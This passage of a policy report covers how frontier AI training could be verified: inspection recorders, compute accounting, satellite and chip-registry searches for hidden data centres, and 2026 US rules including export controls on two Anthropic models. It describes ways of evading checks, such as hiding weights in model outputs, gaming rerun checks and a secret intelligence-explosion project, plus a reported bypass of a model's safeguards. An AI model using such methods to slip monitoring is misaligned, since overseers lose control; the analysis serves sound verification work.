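2. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure checking facility.
3. The facility confirms that the data match the fingerprints, then repeats the declared work to see whether it produces the same data.

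An operator can't invent a more innocent version of a record afterwards, because its fingerprint would be different. Inspectors also don't need to check every record. If one in 1,000 is false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, no matter how many records there are.

The recorder monitors data crossing the site's boundary. It is meant to stop a company from getting the results of a secret training run out, but it doesn't directly detect the run itself. Data must also have no other way out, so the site needs guards, cameras and design checks. Devices on the network between accelerators could show more of the training itself, and Cankaya and colleagues are working on that separately.

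Even with the recorder in place, some information could be hidden in a model's legitimate answers and leave the site that way. Cankaya and colleagues put the worst case at about 40 megabits a second for a fully used site with 200,000 GPUs, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The main remedy is to make the model's answers exactly reproducible, so that the checking facility can spot any change. Some developers have done this under fixed conditions.

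Nobody has built the full device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. Cankaya and colleagues point out that similar equipment already handles such speeds, and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Limiting connections and reading power meters

Inspectors can sometimes rule out a large training run without looking at any data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. This leaves enough capacity to answer text questions but makes it impractical for the groups to share results after every training step. They rate the feasibility as high and estimate that development would take less than a year.

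Limiting connection speeds works well for a site that should only be serving users, but it doesn't help at a site that is allowed to train. The connections might also be too slow for images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could make the limit ineffective.

Inspectors could look at the code to confirm that the chips were running a permitted program, and measure how much power the chips drew. After that they would monitor only the power meter, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within two years, but they consider power readings easy to disguise if inspectors haven't first seen the code.

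### Repeating samples of the declared work

Rerunning parts of a training run gives inspectors the most detail about it. The company keeps checkpoints and a record of the data, code, settings and random seeds. Inspectors pick a short stretch, load the checkpoint saved at its start onto trusted machines, repeat the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the two match closely enough, the declared data and program very probably produced that stretch. The same records let inspectors check almost any property of the run, including the model's design.

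This would require a developer to keep frequent checkpoints. The main phase of K2-Horizon's training produced roughly 1,800, which would divide it into about 1,800 stretches, and repeating ten of them would take under 1% of the original computing. But the team usually kept only one checkpoint in 20, which would make each stretch 20 times as long. Keeping all 1,800 copies of the weights would take about 1.4 petabytes of storage, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

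Scher and Thiergart rate rerunning as only moderately feasible, with one to five years of development. Results may not match exactly even when the company is honest, so inspectors have to decide how much difference to tolerate. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to pass the check as an open problem. Rerunning also confirms only the work that the company declared.

Inspectors could also read the training code, a method that needs hardly any new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that companies submit all the code for training on monitored chips, so that inspectors can look for prohibited new methods. Inspectors could check the training data too, for example by looking for AI-written text if a rule restricted its use.

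### Adding up the computing

To find undeclared runs, inspectors can compare the work they have confirmed with everything the site could have done. Suppose it has 100,000 accelerators that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of this capacity on average for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take the whole site 29 days. To rule out an undeclared run of that size, inspectors have to confirm what at least 71% of the computing was used for, because the other 29% would be just enough for the run.

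The 40% figure for how much of their capacity the chips used must also be accurate. If they had really run at 50%, they would have done another 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nearly a whole run of 10²⁶. This is why Baker and colleagues want sensors that measure how much of their capacity the chips are using. Companies can also disagree in good faith about which operations to count. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so in an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run that needs 10²⁵ operations ends up using 1.5 × 10²⁵.

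Scher and Thiergart rate this accounting as moderately feasible, needing less than a year of development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a version for companies that agree to slow down. Each company would log all its computing, sort it into work that makes AI more capable and other work, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

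At the site in the example, 6% of the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a fifth of a 10²⁶ run, so the audit could still rule out a run of that size, but not one of 10²⁵.

### Do computing limits track ability?

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he considers the amount of computing used in training an insufficient guide to a model's abilities. A rule that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

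Limits on only the first stage of training, pretraining, would miss even more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

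One response is to lower the compute threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company expects a threshold at that level to affect it more than most rivals because it believes it trains more efficiently. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports former White House adviser David Sacks's objection that such a threshold could burden smaller developers. He estimates that leading models are trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs.

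A lower limit also makes inspection harder. The site in the example could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in under three days, so inspectors would have to account for 97% of its computing to rule out such a run. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, as it did for language models from 2012 to 2023, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

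In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that whether this is bad news depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, but the strongest may well have required more. Nesov guesses that one of the strongest, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He also guesses that newer methods are three times as efficient, in which case matching it would still take about 10²⁶ operations.

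Belfield argues for limits because companies often learn what a model can do only after training it, while regulators can know beforehand how much computing is planned. A limit can therefore trigger closer checks before the model exists, even if it is a poor measure of danger. But Belfield assumed in 2024 that progress would keep depending heavily on scale, and accepted that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case. Kaplan's figures suggest that this has started to happen.

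Koopmanschap and Barten argue that falling compute limits needn't make inspection unworkable at declared sites, because inspectors there monitor every chip. Inspection costs more as more sites come under the rules, but they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. This is a good defence of counting compute to see what a company is doing, though it doesn't make the count a good measure of danger. Kaplan wants to judge developers by a combination of what their finished models can do, how well the models can escape monitoring, and how much of the development AI does itself. Inspectors would then have to spend more time testing models.

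### When inspection exposes what security protects

Every method that shows inspectors more also gives them more to steal. The SL5 draft bans cameras from the rooms that hold protected models, which is where inspectors want to put them. It also requires deep vetting of the people who handle the weights, including their foreign contacts, which is a problem for an inspector who works for a rival state. Even a careful look at the power and cooling equipment could help somebody plan sabotage.

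The risk of exposing secrets varies widely between inspection methods. Counting chips reveals the size of a cluster, which satellite images may already suggest. Reading code is far riskier for the developer, because a valuable research idea can fit into a few lines that an inspector could remember. Rerunning requires the code, data and weights together. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of this information in some possible futures to that of the location of a country's nuclear weapons. A data centre that reran samples for several countries would hold secrets from all of them and would be an obvious target for spies.

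Inspectors worry that an operator who supplies the inspection equipment can make it report anything, while the operator may suspect that equipment supplied by the inspectors is a listening device. Both sides therefore need equipment they can check for themselves.

Cankaya and colleagues try to solve this with simple optics. A passive splitter divides the light in the fibre that carries fingerprints to the inspectors, so the operator gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive and can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Where the recorder needs random numbers, each side contributes one and commits to it before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. The two sides never have to trust the same processor, so they avoid the difficult problem of proving that a chip has no hidden flaw.

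For equipment that does need a shared processor, Aarne and Petrie suggest supervising the processor's production. They would station representatives of each bloc in the factory, send finished processors to randomly chosen testing laboratories, and give each customer a random selection, so that anyone who altered a batch couldn't direct it to a particular site. This takes much longer to set up than splitting a beam of light, but it could support more detailed checks.

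Another remedy is to reveal only whether the operator complied. The secret material would go into a closed facility that both sides had inspected, and only a result such as "below the limit" or "not below the limit" would come out. The inspectors would learn nothing about the training method. But Scher and Thiergart think that preventing leaks from the facility could require new hardware or very strict security. A finding of non-compliance without supporting details could also start a serious dispute, because the accused state would have to accept it or reveal the protected secrets to defend itself.

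States can also choose methods that need less access. Slow connections between groups of chips can rule out a large training run without anybody reading the code. Scher and Thiergart mention that inspectors who look briefly at code could live at the site and have limited contact with their home country. If an operator won't reveal a workload, it can switch the chips off, and inspectors can confirm this from the power supply. This protects the secret completely but stops any useful service the chips were providing.

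Security can help inspection as well as conflict with it. A site built to the SL5 draft has guarded doors, approved code, detailed logs and strict limits on outgoing data, all of which would help an inspector. Inspectors also need fewer recorders at a site with few exits. Strong protection of weights makes it easier to monitor how people use a model, because all the copies stay in known places. The conflict is worst when inspectors need to understand the training itself.

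The problem of leaks is also milder within one country, where a government can vet its own inspectors and punish them for leaking. Companies would still worry that an inspector might later work for a competitor. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

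### What exists in 2026

No government or company appears to have announced a field trial of the full set of methods at a frontier site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concludes that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that don't yet exist at the standard needed, including cryptographic proof that training followed the rules and verification that preserves privacy. The recorder by Cankaya and colleagues exists only as a design and a software simulation. Anthropic's October prototype, which checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, could help prove that a company is running the model it declared, but it doesn't show how the company trained that model.

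The nearest thing to on-site inspection is a voluntary plan by Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company reports how it divides its computing and says it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations. They would get access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, check safety practices and monitor key figures, including the use of computing. This avoids most of the technical problems because Anthropic has decided to trust the evaluators, but a rival government is unlikely to get the same access. The plan could still show whether outsiders can understand a frontier developer's records, as inspectors would also need to do under any stricter system.

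## How could an undeclared data centre or training run be found?

Inspectors could account for every chip at every declared site and still miss an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres, and for large scattered collections of chips, as a separate task. Similarly, the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the self-reporting asked of developers under EU, US and Chinese rules doesn't replace outside checks.

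A secret training run at a declared data centre should leave some of the site's computing unaccounted for. If the site itself is secret, the evidence has to come from other sources.

### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's tracking of data centres is the best public demonstration of what satellite images can reveal. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Even low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put up the walls. Epoch AI also searches permits and other documents for the exact address. The analysts estimate the computers' power use from the cooling equipment. Their estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where they knew the true cooling capacity. In other cases, Epoch AI found that the estimates differed from other evidence by a factor of 1.5 at most. The method also works abroad. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*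 lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger site in China.

Epoch AI mostly measures sites that have already been publicly reported, which is easier than finding one that nobody has mentioned. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company statements aren't reliable enough on their own.

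In a test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, but missed all four smaller ones. Larger sites are easier to recognise mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt AI site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs the kind of cooling plant normally found on much larger buildings. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. Smaller AI sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses. This is one small study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

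Infrared images show heat, which helps to establish whether a building is in use, but factories also give off heat. Even accurate detection software would produce many false alarms. If it searched a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, analysts would have to check 1,000 false leads to find perhaps a handful of real sites.

### Electricity and equipment orders

A large data centre needs high-capacity power lines, which could reveal its location. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that public satellite images already show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. If utilities cooperate, investigators can also search their records for customers that use a lot of electricity steadily day and night.

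Cryptocurrency mines are the most obvious source of false alarms. The US government has identified 137, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, and the largest draw up to 500 megawatts each. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories can also cause false alarms because they use power steadily. Utility records don't cover a site that generates all its own power, though gas turbines on that scale are easy to photograph.

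Orders for large transformers, chillers and network switches could reveal a big site before it opens. Some transformers take years to arrive, so the order may be the earliest evidence. But many industries buy transformers and chillers, and a small site can use equipment that suppliers sell routinely. Such orders are most useful in combination. For example, a company with no known data centre that buys both industrial chillers and thousands of fast network connections deserves a closer look.

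### One large site or forty small ones

How easily undeclared computing can be found depends greatly on whether the chips are in one place. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and supplies them with 237 megawatts. The table divides the same computing capacity and power evenly among smaller sites.

| Number of sites | H100-equivalents at each | Power at each | What images would probably show |
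|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199,000 | 237 megawatts | An obvious data centre, with its own substation |
| 20 | About 10,000 | 12 megawatts | Unusually heavy cooling for the size of the building |
| 40 | About 5,000 | 6 megawatts | Little that stands out, on the evidence so far |
| 200 | About 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | Cooling like that of many commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is roughly the power used by 9,000 American homes, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all the sites above 10 megawatts in a few years, but probably not all the smaller ones. Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

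More efficient chips make this problem worse because a site can hold more computing power without drawing more electricity. At Omaha's present efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Omaha to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000.

Splitting the computing across many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips that have to be made, sold and delivered. It probably increases the number of people involved, since forty sites need forty sets of technicians and electricians. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that each site employs fewer people and attracts less attention, but investigators need only one good source to start tracing the other sites. Sharing a training run between sites also takes coordination, so somebody must know about more than one of them.

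### Following chips from factory to rack

A chip registry would record each accelerator's serial number at the factory and every change of owner or location until the chip is scrapped. Inspectors could then compare the records with the chips in the racks. Location checks by the chips could keep the registry current between visits.

Scher and Thiergart think an international agreement should track chips first and data centres second. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant AI chips. Most data centres don't use them, and AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power consumption in 2024. Inspecting every medium-sized data centre would therefore waste a lot of effort and force governments to open classified computer rooms that may contain no AI chips.

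Investigators can already learn much more from sales records about who owns the chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 78% of them (15.7 million) to their owners, but it had looked only for large sites and had located those housing 15% of the chips. Of the other 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

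The draft treaty suggests that sales records would help investigators find even a secret state project, because its chips probably passed through traceable channels. A registry would mainly miss chips sold before it began. If it covered every new chip, investigators would need to search for the old ones only once, and the hidden stock would shrink as chips failed. Poor records would also cause false alarms, because a chip scrapped without being reported looks the same in the registry as one in a secret cluster.

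One such comparison involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used ownership records to trace the structure behind a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Bloomberg reported the same sum for Megaspeed.

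In a larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. According to the indictment, the front company couldn't have stored or used that many. A registry could have exposed this before delivery if buyers had to show that they had enough space and power for the servers.

### How many chips have been smuggled?

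CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 despite export controls, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to a median of 660,000 H100s had been diverted to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing and 3% of the world's.

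Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the public allegations about missing or diverted chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000.

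The weakest part of the first method is its estimate of the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 300,000 smuggled chips were detected, the total would be 375,000 at an 80% detection rate and 3 million at 10%, before any discount for false allegations.

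Trade statistics can also point to smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs offices can also classify the same goods differently, so such a gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

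At the speed assumed for the example site in the previous section, 660,000 accelerators working together could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under five days. But there is no sign that the smuggled chips are all in one place. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Selling these chips is legal within China, so the buyers may have no reason to hide them from their own government. The estimates therefore measure smuggling past American controls, and the number of chips in secret training sites is probably far lower.

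### People who know

Whistleblowers can reveal a site of any size, and they may know its purpose, which satellite images may not show. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. In practice, colleagues influence each other, and a state can choose loyal staff and frighten the rest, so the true chances could be much lower.

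Baker and colleagues suggest programmes in which staff report privately and only on narrowly defined violations. This limits the exposure of a company's legitimate secrets, but it doesn't help an employee whose government punishes anyone who talks to foreigners. False reports are also likely, since an employee may misunderstand a secret project that has nothing to do with AI, or want to hurt their employer.

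Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and combine what they learn with images and sales records, all without the consent of the state they are watching. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, days after Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency about it. American officials said they had known about the site for several years. The case shows that agencies can find a secret facility well before it starts work, but may not tell inspectors promptly. Other governments must then decide whether to believe evidence whose sources the agency won't reveal, which is harder if the agency belongs to a rival.

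### Inspecting a suspect site

A short-notice inspection can show whether a suspicious building contains thousands of AI accelerators or a cryptocurrency mine. This works for a site of any size, but inspectors must first know where the site is. Six of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections.

Finding the chips doesn't prove what they were used for, but if the rules required the operator to declare the site, failing to do so is already a violation. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation too.

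Since 1997, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has been able to demand an inspection of a suspect site in another member state at as little as 12 hours' notice, but no member is known to have done so. A state that makes a wrong accusation loses credibility, may have exposed a source, and can expect a demand for an inspection in return. An AI agreement might avoid some of these problems by giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year that need no accusation, so that using them would be routine.

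### How large could a secret project be, and for how long?

Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that the largest hidden cluster could have at most about a million chips, which is how many they think nobody could trace. They think a secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide but can't rule it out, and they are less confident that a site with 10,000 would be difficult to hide. These judgements are based on public information, so they don't account for what intelligence agencies can do.

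In "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China agree to police AI together. Both countries control the supply of new chips and use sales records to find the old ones. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 missing out of 20.2 million.

At the speed used above, a hidden project with 300,000 accelerators would need less than ten days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, so this level of detection wouldn't prevent a secret run of that size. However, the group calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. This assumes that progress depends heavily on computing, of which the hidden project would have very little. The estimate fails once small, academic-grade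 clusters can train a dangerous model, and Kaplan's figures for Claude suggest that computing needs are already falling quickly.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a project that would need to stay secret for only a few months. If AI systems that automate research could produce extremely powerful successors in that time, a company might want to hide the work, for example because it feared that its government would take control of the model. It could start with a frontier model and a large data centre that everyone already knew about. It wouldn't need to smuggle chips or construct a building, so satellite images and sales records would show nothing unusual. Its staff, and any evaluators working inside the company, would be best placed to notice in time.

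## What do governments require and supervise today?

No American federal law now requires a company to tell the government that it is training a frontier model. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and describe how they protected the resulting weights, both physically and digitally. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

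American states, the European Union and China now have rules that cover some aspects of the physical security and oversight of frontier AI training data centres, though most of these rules were written for other purposes.

| Measure | What it covers | Who checks | Can officials enter a site or see training records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force in December 2026** | | | |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' plans for protecting weights; serious incidents | State attorney general and emergency office | No right of entry; companies send summaries of some risk assessments |
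| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Weights, the model's physical infrastructure, training documents | European Commission | Can demand documents and access to the model; no express right to enter a data centre |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Companies that sell data centre or cloud services | National authorities | Can inspect sites and demand security records |
| China's generative AI measures | AI services offered to the public | Internet regulator and other agencies | Can demand explanations of training data and algorithms |
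| China's police inspection rules | Internet companies, including data centre providers | Police | Can enter machine rooms and copy security records |
| **Not yet in force, or voluntary** | | | |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | New state office | No right of entry |
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | Computing environment of AI data centres | Nobody | No |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data centres above a certain size | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Would allow inspections |

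### Federal standards in the United States

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to create new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, working with industry. This recommendation appears under a heading about data centres for military and intelligence use, so it isn't mainly about commercial training sites.

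The first public result is the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, known as SP 800-239. NIST's information technology laboratory wrote it together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. The public could comment until 25 September 2026. The draft lists 14 threats and challenges, from insiders and tampered firmware to floods of requests that overload a service. Its recommendations fall into six groups:

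- stronger protection of the access zone
- more monitoring and logging
- zero trust, combined with security features in the hardware
- human approval of critical actions
- training that can continue when equipment fails
- security and compliance checks built in from the start

The last of these could help outside oversight, because Guo and Tomlinson want data centres to produce continuous compliance results that users and exporters can trust. They don't say which authority, if any, would receive the results.

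Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge a lack of established standards specifically for AI data centre security. Their draft is only a preliminary step towards one. It sets no pass mark and, unlike RAND's security levels, doesn't grade protection by the strength of the attacker. The separate effort on physical security may draw on talks at NIST's July workshop, whose programme included a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 Task Force's adaptation of the rules for classified rooms, and Tomlinson's framework for a data centre security standard.

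Private companies don't have to follow the draft, but federal contracting rules could make it binding on some of them. The law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that NIST's main catalogue of security controls was also only guidance until the government wrote it into its rules for contractors. If the same happened to the draft, a developer would have to meet the standard at sites that serve the government, but perhaps not at a separate site where it trains the model.

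CAISI's supervision is also voluntary, and covers models rather than buildings. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), major developers have agreed to let it test models before release for dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, builds on this. The National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Officials would see what the finished model can do, but the order gives them no access to training logs or the data centre. It also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

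### Would critical infrastructure status help?

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water. Data centres have no sector of their own and currently come under information technology and communications. In the United States, critical infrastructure status mainly brings help. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence as forms of this help, which is often free.

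A House subcommittee discussed a separate sector for data centres on 29 April 2026, at a hearing that the House Homeland Security Committee had announced as covering the communications and IT sectors. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the current system doesn't make clear which agency should understand the risk or lead the response to an attack. Robert Mayer of the trade group USTelecom saw benefits in a coordinating council for data centres alone. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, preferred a sector that also includes cloud companies, since the owners are often the same. Three cloud companies have 63% of the market. Scott Algeier, who runs an industry group that shares threat information, said data centres were already part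 of the discussions.

The same subcommittee held another hearing on 4 June about how frontier models and AI coding tools affect cybersecurity, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) asks Congress for a single federal framework to cover physical attacks on data centres. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, called for a new AI sector that would include model weights, chips and data centres. The group wants CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to lead it. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that choosing a lead agency would start a fight between agencies over jurisdiction.

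CISA seems unconvinced that a whole industry should be labelled critical infrastructure. In GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, CISA's acting director, Andersen, describes AI as a capability that depends on other infrastructure. He thinks the data centres behind it are "probably critical", but wants to identify the particular systems whose loss would do the most damage. This approach is a sensible way to spend a limited budget. It would probably favour sites that serve hospitals and banks over a site that only trains models, since few people would notice at first if training stopped.

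Help also depends on agencies being able to provide it. Bloomberg Government reported in April that a partial government shutdown had halted CISA's study of how data centre failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare. The Trump administration abolished the previous framework for working with infrastructure operators in 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security did not propose a replacement until July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

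The United States has a binding federal standard for the physical security of the electricity grid, but no equivalent for data centres. Federal regulators approved the grid standard, CIP-014, after the Metcalf shooting. It requires owners of the most important transmission substations to assess the threat of physical attack, write a security plan and have an outside party review it. It applies only where the loss of a substation could destabilise the wider grid, so it may not cover the substation that feeds a given data centre. Data centre operators do have some general duties, which mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Bloomberg Government mentions contracts, state laws on reporting data breaches, and the disclosure of some incidents to the financial regulator.

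### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law written for frontier developers. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.

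SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of protection. A company complies if it follows the plans it publishes, even modest ones, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it falls short of them. The state attorney general enforces this but gets no new right to enter a data centre. The company can black out details that would endanger security, as long as it keeps the full version for five years.

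Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A spy could therefore copy a model without triggering the reporting requirement, even though the law asks companies to describe how they prevent such theft.

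SB 53 is more useful against secret development. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, including models they never release. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Both measures depend on the company or its staff to supply the information.

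SB 53's threshold has quickly become outdated. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, so they don't count as frontier models under the law. The law still covers a company that has trained even one model above the threshold, but the company's duties mostly concern those larger models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's law. It sets a stricter deadline than California's for reporting an incident, 72 hours, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial services department to oversee developers. The office could matter more than the fines, since permanent staff can learn to read developers' documents critically. Pillsbury (2026) notes that a bipartisan draft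 bill in Congress in June would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The strongest step any American authority took in 2026 was to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it required no AI law. Anthropic received the letter imposing the controls on 12 June, three days after it released the models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

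Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, which is why the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by suspending both models worldwide.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company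 and had seen the research, also described it as ordinary defensive work.

The public evidence therefore suggests that this technique added little danger. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own assessment.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" and said a licence was no longer needed.

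Anthropic also promised closer cooperation, including earlier government access to its most capable models, joint research teams and a share of its computing power for government tests. These promises go further than the executive order of 2 June, which asks developers only for voluntary access. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to demand a licence. Developers will presumably consider this when deciding whether to give access voluntarily. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

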